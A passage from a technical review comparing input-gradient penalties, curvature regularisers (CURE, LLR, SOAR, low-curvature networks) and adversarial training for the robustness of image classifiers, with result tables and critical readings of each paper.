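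1. Compute g, scale it to unit length to get a direction d, and treat d as a constant from then on.
2. Compute the loss again at x + hd, a short step h = 0.01 away.
3. Penalise the squared slope between the two points, $\big((L(x+hd)-L(x))/h\big)^2$, which approximates the squared ℓ2 norm of g.

Against ℓ∞ attacks, d is the sign of the gradient divided by the square root of the number of inputs, and the result is approximately proportional to the gradient's squared ℓ1 norm. All of this requires only ordinary backpropagation.

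In the three-input example, the gradient has length 1.006, but the shortcut estimates it as 1.020 because the loss bends upward along d. Finlay and Oberman count this error as a benefit, because lowering the estimate also requires keeping the loss from bending. The shortcut also makes the two approaches less distinct, since it runs the network on images shifted very slightly in a harmful direction.

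### Early results

In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) tested double backpropagation as a defence on a small convolutional network, using handwritten digits, house numbers and letters in various typefaces. On adversarial examples made for other networks, the penalised network generally outperformed an adversarially trained one at large perturbations. But Ross and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that it appeared vulnerable to attacks that used its own gradients. The adversarially trained network was also trained on FGSM examples, which gave no robustness against PGD in Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the penalty would fare against PGD training.

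In the paper's pilot study, 11 people looked at digits that an attacker had altered until a network misclassified them. People agreed with the wrong label 16.4% of the time when the attack targeted a network trained with the gradient penalty, compared with 2.0% for an ordinary network. The attack more often had to change what the digit looked like to fool the penalised network. The sample is too small to put much weight on the exact figures.

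Finlay and Oberman made the comparison with PGD-style adversarial training two years later. They trained ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked 1,000 images with four methods, two of them chosen because they can get past masked gradients without relying on local slopes. Converted from error rates to accuracies, their ℓ∞ results were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust at 2/255 | Robust at 8/255 |
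|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.64% | 29.18% | 1.06% |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.55% | 75.08% | 29.59% |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 90.98% | 81.53% | 41.31% |
| Seven-step adversarial, 2/255 | 93.83% | 83.20% | 46.10% |
| Seven-step adversarial, 8/255 | 83.67% | 77.14% | 53.98% |

The paper calls the penalty competitive and reports that adversarial training leads by about five points. That fits the network trained against attacks of 2/255, but the one trained at 8/255 leads by almost 13 points at that radius. The 2/255 network also beats both penalised networks in every column, including clean accuracy. On these figures, the penalty required less computation but did not improve the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness.

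Under ℓ2 attacks, the average perturbation needed to fool the network was 0.81 with the stronger penalty, against 0.74 for the best adversarially trained network. However, the adversarially trained networks had been trained against ℓ∞ attacks, not ℓ2. On ImageNet, the shortcut raised the share of images with the right label among the network's top five guesses from 9.79% to 47.21% under attacks of size 2/255, but the share was only 4.07% at 8/255. Finlay and Oberman did not train an adversarial baseline on ImageNet because it would have taken too long.

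Results like these gave the penalty a reputation for needing less compute than adversarial training but working less well, especially on large datasets. Researchers also distrusted it because several earlier defences that relied on small gradients had turned out to mask them.

### The ImageNet result

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, challenged that view on ImageNet. They used Swin-B, a vision transformer that applies attention within small windows of the image, and trained it on

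$$0.8\,L + 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1 ,$$

with ε = 4/255. The factor σ = 0.225 is there because the network receives pixel values divided by that number, which stretches the radius by the same factor. If both weights were 1, the objective would be the first-order estimate of the worst-case loss. With 0.8 and 1.2, the penalty is 1.5 times as strong relative to the clean loss, as if the radius were 6/255.

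Their adversarial baseline used PGD-3 and a recipe that was then the state of the art on ImageNet. Both methods started from a network already trained in the ordinary way, and both ran for 100 epochs. The penalised run used half the learning rate and phased the penalty in over the first five epochs. AutoAttack gave these results:

| Training | Clean accuracy | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
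| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| PGD-3 adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

Against attacks of 4/255, the penalty reaches 92% of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy, with slightly better clean accuracy and five network passes per batch instead of eight. The gap in robust accuracy is 4.54 points at 4/255, 1.18 at 2/255 and 0.42 at 1/255. It should shrink like this if the penalty controls the linear part of the loss and adversarial training also controls some of the rest. However, the gaps at 2/255 and 1/255 may understate the advantage of adversarial training, because the network was trained against attacks of 4/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues acknowledge that one trained at a smaller radius might do better against these weaker attacks.

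A heavier penalty narrows the gap. After 30 more epochs with the weights changed to 0.6 and 1.4, robust accuracy at 4/255 rose to 52.48%, but clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points. At radii not used in its training, the penalised network's accuracy fell only gradually, and under 100-step PGD it stayed within ten points of the comparison network's up to 32/255. The researchers checked for gradient masking and found no sign of it.

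Because training started from a pretrained network, the result shows that the penalty can make an accurate network robust, but not that it can train a robust one from scratch. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues argue from earlier work on adversarial training that pretraining changes the exact results but not the overall conclusions. That is plausible for adversarial training, but less certain for a penalty that proved sensitive to conditions early in training.

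The same paper also compares the two methods on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 variant at 8/255. The penalty reached 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.05% for PGD-3 training, but its clean accuracy was higher, at 77.74% compared with 69.81%. The PGD-3 baseline looks weak, though. It scored 48.85% under a 50-step PGD attack with five restarts, whereas Rice and colleagues' early-stopped ResNet-18 had reached 53.1% under PGD-10. The stronger attack explains some of that difference but probably not all. The ImageNet comparison is better evidence because it uses a state-of-the-art recipe.

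On unaltered ImageNet images, where the penalty is applied, the gradient-penalised and adversarially trained Swin networks have input gradients of the same average length, 0.31, compared with 28.7 for the ordinary network. Along the path of a PGD attack, however, the penalised network's gradient and curvature grow faster than those of the adversarially trained network, which leaves it with a higher loss by the end of the path.

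The penalty and FGSM training behaved differently, although the first-order argument also implies that they should behave alike. FGSM training with random starts collapsed on the Swin network after epoch 43, and by epoch 57 the network's accuracy was 52% under FGSM and 9.78% under 100-step PGD. The penalised network never collapsed. A likely reason is that FGSM training measures the loss at the end of one long step, so a network can learn to make the loss curve back down at that point. The penalty measures the slope at the image itself, so lowering the loss at the end of the step does not reduce it.

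Applying the penalty to adversarial images instead of clean ones added little robustness. One epoch of this training, starting from the adversarially trained network, raised robust accuracy from 56.12% to 56.49% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.58 points.

### Why smooth activations matter

The penalty's formula was decades old, but it worked much better this time. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspected that the reason was the activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted input. Swin uses GeLU, while most earlier tests had used ReLU. GeLU and the similar SiLU (also called Swish) look like ReLU with the sharp corner at zero rounded off.

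To isolate the effect of the activation function, the researchers took a ResNet-50 pretrained with ReLU and made copies that used GeLU and SiLU instead. The swap cut clean accuracy to 0%, so they retrained the copies for three epochs and gave the ReLU network three extra epochs as well. They then trained each version for 50 epochs with either the gradient penalty or PGD-3 adversarial training, and tested robustness using AutoAttack with a perturbation size of 4/255.

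| Training | Activation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| Gradient penalty | GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% |
| PGD-3 adversarial | ReLU | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| PGD-3 adversarial | GeLU | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| PGD-3 adversarial | SiLU | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Smooth activations add one or two points to adversarial training and more than 23 to training with the gradient penalty. The ReLU network's low clean accuracy also shows that it failed to learn the task under the penalty, rather than making its weaknesses harder for an attack to find.

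A single unit has output σ(wx + b), where σ is the activation function, and its slope with respect to the input x is wσ′(wx + b). To lower that slope by adjusting the bias b, gradient-based training uses the slope's derivative with respect to b, which is wσ″(wx + b). For ReLU, σ″ is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it does not exist, so penalising the slope provides no gradient for adjusting b.

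A ReLU unit with weight w = 2 and input x = 0 has a slope of 2 when its bias b is 0.01 and a slope of 0 when b is −0.01. This tiny change in b removes the whole slope, but the slope's derivative with respect to b is zero at both values, so gradient-based training gets no signal that changing b would reduce the slope. With SiLU, the slope near b = 0 is about 1 and changes at a rate of about 1 per unit of bias, which training can follow.

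ReLU networks still get some signal from the penalty, because it can shrink the weights and because the cross-entropy loss is itself curved. But the update doesn't account for units switching on and off. A step that should reduce the gradient can switch many units and change the gradient abruptly. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues point out that the input gradient of a ReLU network is not differentiable, so gradient descent on it is not guaranteed to work. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025), which deals with misleading features in training data rather than attacks, switched to GeLU because of a related problem. One of its penalty terms is zero almost everywhere in a ReLU classifier.

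The penalty still made the ReLU networks of Finlay and Oberman, and those of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, much more robust than ordinary ones. Problems arise when the penalty is strong enough to compete with adversarial training. Smooth activations alone are not enough to prevent them. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that training also crashed on smooth networks if the learning rate started too high or the optimiser was not an adaptive one such as Adam, which scales each weight's step separately. They suggest that this may also have caused earlier attempts to fail.

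Too much smoothing can reduce robustness, at least in adversarial training. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) trained CIFAR networks using activation functions with adjustable sharpness. Across three kinds of adversarial training, robust accuracy under AutoAttack peaked when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. By their formula, this value is 0.5 for ordinary SiLU and about 0.8 for GeLU, so both are smoother than the optimum. They trained only one network per setting and did not test the gradient penalty, for which the best value may be different.

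### Work since 2024

No independent attempt to replicate the ImageNet result, successful or failed, had turned up by October 2026. For now the result rests on one research group's work, although the group released its code.

The closest recent test, *DREG* (Martnishn, 2026), is weak evidence on this question. It used a squared ℓ2 input-gradient penalty as a baseline in 960 training runs on small, fully connected networks. Average accuracy was 76.36% with the penalty and 76.27% with no penalty. Some of the runs had corrupted labels or noisy inputs, but none included an adversarial attack, and the first-order argument has little bearing on performance under random noise.

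Other work questions whether the size of the gradient is the right thing to penalise. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained a Swin network so that the gradient of its class scores lined up with the edges in each image, without constraining the gradient's size. The network reached 35.02% under AutoAttack at 4/255, well short of the penalty's 51.58% but well above zero. *DeepDefense* (2025) also constrains direction, by training the input gradient to line up with the input. Perturbations at right angles to the image then have no first-order effect on the loss, though perturbations along it still do.

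Yang et al. (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, object on different grounds. They argue that penalising the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can limit robustness because it makes the label's probability change more smoothly as the image changes. They propose smoothing the probability that the network implicitly assigns to the image itself.

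## The case for penalising curvature around the input

The gradient-norm penalty does not directly control how much the gradient grows between the image and the edge of the allowed set. Curvature penalties target that growth. The idea came from studying how adversarial training changes a network.

### How adversarial training changes the loss around an image

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) took ResNet-18 networks trained normally on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and fine-tuned them on adversarial examples, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. Starting with trained networks let them separate the effect of the adversarial examples from the other changes that occur when a network trains from scratch.

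Before and after fine-tuning, they computed the eigenvalues of the input Hessian at 100 test images. Each eigenvalue gives the curvature of the loss along one direction, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them. In the ordinary networks, a few eigenvalues were large and the rest were close to zero. After fine-tuning, the large ones had shrunk dramatically. (The researchers estimated curvature by comparing gradients a short distance apart. The scores of a ReLU network are piecewise linear, so their exact second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and miss the bends between the pieces.)

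When the loss is flatter, and so closer to linear, an attacker also gains less from extra steps. At 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 38.0% under the one-step FGSM attack to 0.2% under the 20-step PGD-20 attack. The fine-tuned network's accuracy fell only from 61.0% to 56.9%.

A network can be vulnerable to adversarial examples because its loss has a steep slope at the image, high curvature around it, or both. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear, which seems to conflict with blaming curvature, but their argument concerns the slope. Curvature adds to the slope's effect because it can make the loss rise faster than it would if the slope stayed the same as at the image.

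### A bound on the smallest fooling perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made the role of curvature precise for a two-class classifier. Let c be how much the loss must rise before the classifier makes a mistake. For the cross-entropy loss, c is log 2 minus the current loss. Let g be the input gradient and ν the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, and suppose the quadratic approximation of the loss is exact.

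A perturbation of ℓ2 length r raises the loss by at most ‖g‖r through the gradient and at most νr²/2 through the curvature. To fool the classifier, it needs

$$\|g\|\,r + \tfrac{1}{2}\nu r^2 \ge c .$$

Solving for r gives a lower bound on the length of the smallest fooling perturbation r*:

$$\|r^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right).$$

With a gradient norm of 1 and a loss margin c of 1, a curvature of 0 gives a distance of 1 (the limit of the formula as ν shrinks). A curvature of 4 halves the distance to 0.5, and a curvature of 12 reduces it to 0.33. Repeating the calculation with smaller gradients shows what a gradient penalty could achieve at each level of curvature:

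| Curvature ν | Gradient norm 1 | Gradient norm 0.5 | Gradient norm 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | no limit |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

When the loss has no curvature, halving the gradient doubles the safe distance. At a curvature of 12, halving the gradient adds only about 11%, and removing it entirely adds less than a quarter. The best argument for penalising curvature is that a gradient penalty can do little to increase the safe distance in such a case.

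A matching upper bound replaces ‖g‖ with |g·u|, where u is the unit vector along the direction of greatest curvature. The two bounds are equal when the gradient points along u. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured this alignment on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, on a scale from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 afterwards, while a random direction would score about 0.02. With a gradient norm of 1, a margin of 1 and a curvature of 4, the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the network is between 0.50 and 0.61 for an alignment of 0.43, and between 0.50 and 0.52 for an alignment of 0.90.

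The upper bound also means that an adversarial example exists within a distance of √(2c/ν), whatever the gradient. High curvature therefore guarantees vulnerability unless the margin is also large. These results hold only where the quadratic approximation does, and the theorem does not establish how far from the input that is for a real network.

### Deriving CURE

Adversarial fine-tuning both lowered curvature and raised robustness, so the lower curvature could have been a side effect rather than the cause of the robustness. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to lower the curvature directly, without training on adversarial examples, and measured whether robustness increased. Their penalty, curvature regularisation (CURE), takes five steps to derive.

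1. Square the eigenvalues of the input Hessian H and add them up. The sum equals the squared Frobenius norm of H (the sum of its squared entries), so strong curvature in any direction makes it large.
2. Avoid building H, which has over nine million entries for a CIFAR-10 image. The squared Frobenius norm equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random vectors z with independent standard normal entries, so the products Hz are enough.
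3. Approximate each product with two gradients:

$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla L(x+hz)-\nabla L(x)}{h}.$$

4. Use one well-chosen direction instead of many random ones. Only a few directions have high curvature, and a random z nearly always misses them. The gradient tends to lie close to the direction of greatest curvature, so CURE sets z to the sign of the gradient, scaled to unit length.
5. Absorb the factor 1/h² into the weight λ of the penalty.

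The training objective is then

$$L(x) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla L(x+hz)-\nabla L(x)\big\|^2 .$$

The step h sets the scale on which the gradient has to stay constant. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues started from ordinary pretrained networks and trained them for 20 epochs, raising h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five. Using the gradient itself for z instead of its sign gave almost the same results.

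CURE moves the image in the same direction as FGSM. Under FGSM training, a network can reduce its training loss by bending the loss back down at the end of the step. This helps less under CURE, because the bend increases the penalty if it makes the gradient differ between the original and moved images.

On CIFAR-10, CURE gave substantial robustness to PGD-20 at 8/255, though less than PGD training:

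| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet | Ordinary | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet | CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| WideResNet | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

CURE trails adversarial training in robust accuracy by 7.4 points on the smaller network and 4.4 on the larger one, where its clean accuracy is also 4.2 points lower. The abstract's description of this robustness as "on par with adversarial training" is therefore generous. On SVHN, with a radius of 12/255 and PGD-10, CURE reached 28.4% robust accuracy, compared with 33% for a published adversarially trained network.

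The adversarial training figures for CIFAR-10 are Mądry and colleagues' results from 2017, so the gap would probably be wider against an early-stopped baseline. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that their method may fall short because adversarial training controls higher-order effects that a second-order penalty misses, or because they chose poor values for h and λ.

Even so, a network that never trained on the loss of an adversarial example went from 0% to around 40% robust accuracy. As training progressed, curvature fell and robust accuracy rose. The eigenvalues of the final ResNet-18 were very similar to those of the adversarially fine-tuned one. This is fairly good evidence that flattening the loss contributes to robustness. However, the penalty also shrinks with the gradient. If training halves the gradient everywhere, the difference between the two gradients also halves and the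 penalty falls to a quarter. Low-curvature networks, discussed below, provide a way to separate the effect of lower curvature from that of smaller gradients.

### Searching for the worst departure from linearity

CURE compares the gradient at two points along a single line. In the toy network from the first section, the gradient is zero at the test input and everywhere within 0.05 of it, so CURE's penalty is zero for any step shorter than that. But the loss rises by 1 just beyond that distance, still inside the allowed set, and detecting such a rise requires searching for it.

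Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, proposed a penalty that does this. For a perturbation δ, they measure how far the true loss differs from the linear estimate, and then take the largest difference within the radius:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla L(x)\big| .$$

This is nearly the same quantity as Finlay and Oberman's ω, except that the absolute value also counts places where the loss falls below the estimate. For the toy network, γ is 1 at a radius of 0.1. It follows from the definition that no allowed perturbation can change the loss by more than

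$$|\delta\cdot\nabla L(x)| + \gamma(\varepsilon,x).$$

To see how γ relates to robustness, Qin and colleagues adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with different numbers of PGD steps. Training with weak attacks of one or two steps produced a highly irregular loss, with γ around 10, and the networks had no robustness under a strong attack. Training with stronger attacks of four or more steps produced a nearly linear loss, with γ around 0.1, and robust accuracy was about 46%.

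The local linearity regulariser (LLR) makes the loss linear on purpose. Its objective is

$$L(x)+\lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x)+\mu\,\big|\delta^*\cdot\nabla L(x)\big| ,$$

where δ* is the perturbation at which the linear estimate is furthest off. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the loss and the input gradient at the image.
2. Start from a random perturbation in the allowed set, and take several gradient steps that increase the gap between the true loss and the linear estimate.
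3. At the point where the search ends, add λ times the gap and μ times the change in loss that the gradient predicts.
4. Update the weights to lower the total.

Step 2 is almost the same as PGD. It searches the same allowed set with the same kind of steps and has the same weakness, since a search that misses the worst point underestimates the penalty. LLR therefore lacks the main advantage of the other penalties, which is that they need no search. But it can find a rise in the loss far from the image. In the toy network, a quarter of random starts land beyond 0.05, where the search can detect the rise.

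In adversarial training, a network can reduce its training loss by making the loss low wherever a short search ends, even if it is high elsewhere. LLR discourages this because bending the loss downwards at those points increases γ. Qin and colleagues compared the two methods using two search steps for each and, for LLR, γ without the gradient term. The adversarially trained network had 76.6% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at 8/255, while the LLR network had 90.5% clean accuracy and 44.5% robust accuracy.

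With longer searches on CIFAR-10, the gap between the methods was much smaller. These are the paper's main results, with radii of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet:

| Images and network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-40-8 | Adversarial | 85.27% | 49.79% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-40-8 | TRADES | 88.11% | 50.53% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-40-8 | LLR | 86.28% | 52.81% |
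| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | Adversarial | 69.20% | 39.70% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | LLR | 72.70% | 47.00% |

Both attacks ran for 200 steps from 20 random starts. On CIFAR-10, the attack also targeted each wrong class in turn, which would have taken too long with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Qin and colleagues trained all the networks in the table themselves, so the comparison is fairer than CURE's. (Their own CURE version of the same CIFAR-10 network reached 45.51%.)

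The LLR network in the CIFAR-10 rows used 15 search steps, more than double the seven in the standard adversarial recipe. LLR saved steps on ImageNet, where it used two against 30 for adversarial training. Its 7.3-point lead there is large, but it was measured on the first 1,000 test images, and the baseline no longer looks strong. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' PGD-3 recipe reached 56.12% at the same radius in 2024, although with a different, pretrained network.

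LLR did not help at the much larger radius of 16/255 on ImageNet. It reached 6.1% robust accuracy and 51.2% clean accuracy, compared with 6.3% and 64.1% for a published adversarially trained network. Qin and colleagues found that faint parts of other objects had appeared in the attacked images, so they doubt that 16/255 is a sensible radius for ImageNet.

They also tested whether LLR needs its gradient term. For the cross-entropy loss, they proved that

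$$|\delta\cdot\nabla L(x)| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{p_y}\,\big(\gamma+e\big)} ,$$

where p_y is the probability of the correct class and e is the error of a particular quadratic approximation. If p_y is 0.8, γ is 0.01 and e is negligible, the gradient can change the loss by at most 0.16. So making the loss linear should also make the gradient small. The reason is that cross-entropy is itself curved: when the scores change steeply with the input, the loss bends unless the network is very confident.

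Penalising γ alone worked almost as well as the full penalty on CIFAR-10, where adding the gradient term raised a WideResNet-28-8's robust accuracy from 49.38% to 51.13%. The gradient term mattered more on ImageNet, where it raised robust accuracy from 41.30% to 47.00%.

### SOAR and the problem of confident networks

In *SOAR*, Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020) returned to the quadratic approximation and tried to bound its worst case with a single penalty that combines the gradient and the Hessian. Finding the exact maximum over an ℓ∞ set is NP-hard, so they replaced the set with the smallest ℓ2 ball that contains it. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that ball has a radius of 1.74 and includes many perturbations that the attacker is not allowed to use, so the bound is loose.

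To combine the two terms, they appended a 1 to the perturbation and put the Hessian and the gradient into a single matrix **H** with one extra row and column:

$$\mathbf{H}=\begin{bmatrix}\nabla^2 L(x) & \nabla L(x)\\ \nabla L(x)^\top & 1\end{bmatrix}.$$

The worst case of the quadratic approximation is then at most

$$L(x)+\frac{d\varepsilon^2+1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{H}z\|-\frac12 ,$$

where d is the number of inputs and z is a random normal vector. As in CURE, a difference between two gradients stands in for the product with the Hessian. One random z per image worked about as well as several.

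The first version of SOAR failed because the network could make the penalty almost vanish by becoming very confident, without becoming any harder to fool. In principle, any penalty on derivatives of the cross-entropy loss at a clean image has this weakness. In a linear classifier with two classes, the gradient is proportional to 1 − p and the Hessian to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, these factors fall from 0.5 and 0.25 to about 0.01 each. Ma and colleagues found that their networks were nearly 100% confident in their predictions and had masked gradients.

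SOAR first moves the image by one PGD step from a random start, using half the radius. It computes both the loss and the penalty at this new point because the network is less confident there. The penalty uses the other half of the radius. SOAR is partly a form of adversarial training, since it computes its loss on an attacked image.

On a ResNet-10, SOAR reached 56.06% accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255, compared with 42.86% for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was 7.3 points higher. But under APGD-DLR, the targeted attack from AutoAttack that doesn't use cross-entropy, SOAR fell to 18.25% while adversarial training kept 38.99%. A first-order version of SOAR reached 27.56% under the same attack. The second-order term had mostly made the network resistant to attacks on the cross-entropy loss.

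Ma and colleagues reported this failure and suggested three possible causes: overfitting to cross-entropy attacks, some remaining gradient masking, and a bound too loose to be useful at the full radius. SOAR did better at smaller radii, but at 4/255 its accuracy under APGD-DLR was 52.64%, compared with 60.11% for adversarial training. SOAR's results show why it matters that a bound on a quadratic approximation does not measure how well the approximation fits.

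Ma and colleagues also could not reproduce the published results of CURE and LLR, although Qin and colleagues had trained CURE networks successfully. Research has since moved towards using curvature inside adversarial training. For example, *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the size of one-step attacks to the curvature of the loss.

### Is low curvature enough?

CURE, LLR and SOAR all shrink the gradient along with the curvature, so their results can't show which of the two matters more. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, separated them by defining normalised curvature as the spectral norm of the Hessian (its largest eigenvalue in absolute value) divided by the length of the gradient:

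$$C(x)=\frac{\|\nabla^2 L(x)\|}{\|\nabla L(x)\|} ,$$

with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. Doubling the loss doubles both norms and leaves C unchanged. A network can therefore have a steep loss with low normalised curvature, or a gentle loss with high normalised curvature.

Their low-curvature networks control C through the design of the layers. A linear layer has no curvature of its own, so all the bending comes from the activation functions, and the layers before them can magnify it. Srinivas and colleagues used the activation

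$$s(a)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1+e^{\beta a}}{2} ,$$

which approaches ReLU when β is large and a straight line when β is small. Its normalised curvature never exceeds β. Training learns a β for each such layer and penalises large values, and further constraints stop the linear layers from magnifying their inputs too much. None of this involves input gradients, so it is cheaper than CURE. An ablation found that the new activation reduced curvature as much on its own as with the other constraints.

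Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and attacked them with PGD in the ℓ2 norm. The gradient and curvature figures are averages over test images, and the robust accuracies are for a radius of 0.2:

| Training | Gradient norm | Normalised curvature | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% | 16.1% |
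| Low curvature | 22.0 | 70 | 77.2% | 17.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% | 38.1% |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3% | 42.7% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0% | 45.0% |

Low curvature alone barely improved robustness. The low-curvature network had about three quarters less normalised curvature than the ordinary network, which brought it nearly to the level of the adversarially trained network, but its robust accuracy was only 1.6 points higher. Its gradient was still as large as the ordinary network's, so a small perturbation could still push an input across the decision boundary even with little curvature.

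CURE's results weaken the claim that reduced curvature explains its robustness. CURE has the same average gradient norm as the gradient penalty, to within rounding, and its robust accuracy is less than one percentage point higher. Its normalised curvature is higher than the gradient penalty's. These results suggest that CURE works largely by shrinking the gradient.

The combined row supports penalising curvature in addition to the gradient. Adding the low-curvature design to the gradient penalty raised robust accuracy by 0.8 points at a radius of 0.05, 2.3 at 0.1, 3.8 at 0.15 and 4.6 at 0.2, with no loss of clean accuracy. The quadratic approximation predicts this growth, because the effect of curvature on the loss grows with the square of the distance, while the gradient's effect grows only in proportion to it.

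However, the approximation does not explain adversarial training's lead. To second order, the loss can rise by at most

$$r\,\|\nabla L\|\,\big(1+\tfrac12\,r\,C\big)$$

within an ℓ2 radius r. With the averages from the table and r = 0.2, this comes to about 7 for the combined method and 12 for adversarial training, so the combined method should be more robust. It trails by 2.3 points instead. This check is rough, because averages hide differences between images, but it suggests that adversarial training also controls the loss further away, where the derivatives at the image are a poor guide.

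Several features of the test limit how far these results generalise. The largest radius, 0.2, is less than half the standard ℓ2 radius of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. The adversarial baseline trained with only three PGD steps at a radius of 0.1, half the largest radius in the test. Srinivas and colleagues also chose the strongest penalties that did not reduce clean accuracy, and heavier ones might have made the models more robust.

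Their paper also describes low curvature as necessary for robustness, but the supporting proposition is an upper bound on the change in the loss, which shows only that a small gradient and low curvature are together sufficient. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' upper bound on the fooling distance is a better argument for necessity, because it guarantees a nearby adversarial example when curvature is high and the margin is modest.

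In four of the networks, including the one trained with the gradient penalty, gradient and Hessian norms were more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, while normalised curvature was almost the same on both. Controlling curvature through the layers may therefore generalise better than penalising derivatives at individual training images, although low normalised curvature helps little if the gradient stays large.

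### How much curvature the activations should have

Yu and colleagues (2026) found the highest robust accuracy when the activation function's largest second derivative lay between 4 and 10, which suggests that the smoothest activations are not the best choice, even if activ. functions are the source of a network's curvature. They used three families of activations built from softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, with a parameter α that makes the bend sharper. The largest second derivative is α/4, α/2 or α, depending on the family. Robust accuracy followed three different curves when plotted against α, but the curves nearly coincided when plotted against the largest second derivative, for values below 15.

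At a second derivative of 7, these activations beat the common ones in adversarial training. The networks here are ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, tested with AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Activation | Largest second derivative | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU (Swish) | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| GeLU | 0.8 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| Tuned Swish family | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |
| ReLU | infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |

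Yu and colleagues explain the optimum as a trade-off. When the second derivative is too small, the activation is almost a straight line and the network can't represent complicated functions. In ordinary training, clean accuracy also dropped when the second derivative fell below about 4. When the second derivative is too large, the loss becomes sharper, which they associate with poor robustness on new images.

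Other evidence is less consistent. Qin and colleagues compared ReLU with plain softplus, whose second derivative never exceeds 0.25, far below the supposed optimum. Softplus raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained WideResNet-40-8 from 46.89% to 49.79%, but made almost no difference with TRADES (50.84% with ReLU, 50.53% with softplus).

Yu and colleagues' result is also weaker evidence about input curvature than it seems, because the sharpness in their explanation is curvature with respect to the weights. They measured it on networks trained without any attacks, and did not measure input curvature. A network can also offset a sharper activation by shrinking the weights before it and enlarging the weights after it, which leaves the network's function, and so its input curvature, unchanged. The range from 4 to 10 is therefore best read as a setting that helps adversarial training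 find good weights, not as a guide to how curved the loss around an image should be.

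## The case for changing the optimiser and training on clean data

Adversarial training and the gradient and curvature penalties all do extra computation on the inputs at each training step. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains on ordinary images and changes only how the optimiser computes each weight update. Foret and colleagues introduced it in 2020 to raise clean accuracy, and later researchers found that it also makes networks somewhat more robust to adversarial attacks. This is attractive because SAM tends to raise clean accuracy, which adversarial training usually lowers.

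### How SAM updates the weights

A training step with SAM runs as follows.

1. Take a batch of clean images and compute the gradient of their average loss with respect to the weights.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ along that gradient, which raises the loss. The shift is

$$v = \rho\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L(\theta)}{\|\nabla_\theta L(\theta)\|}.$$

3. Compute the gradient again at the shifted weights θ + v, using the same images.
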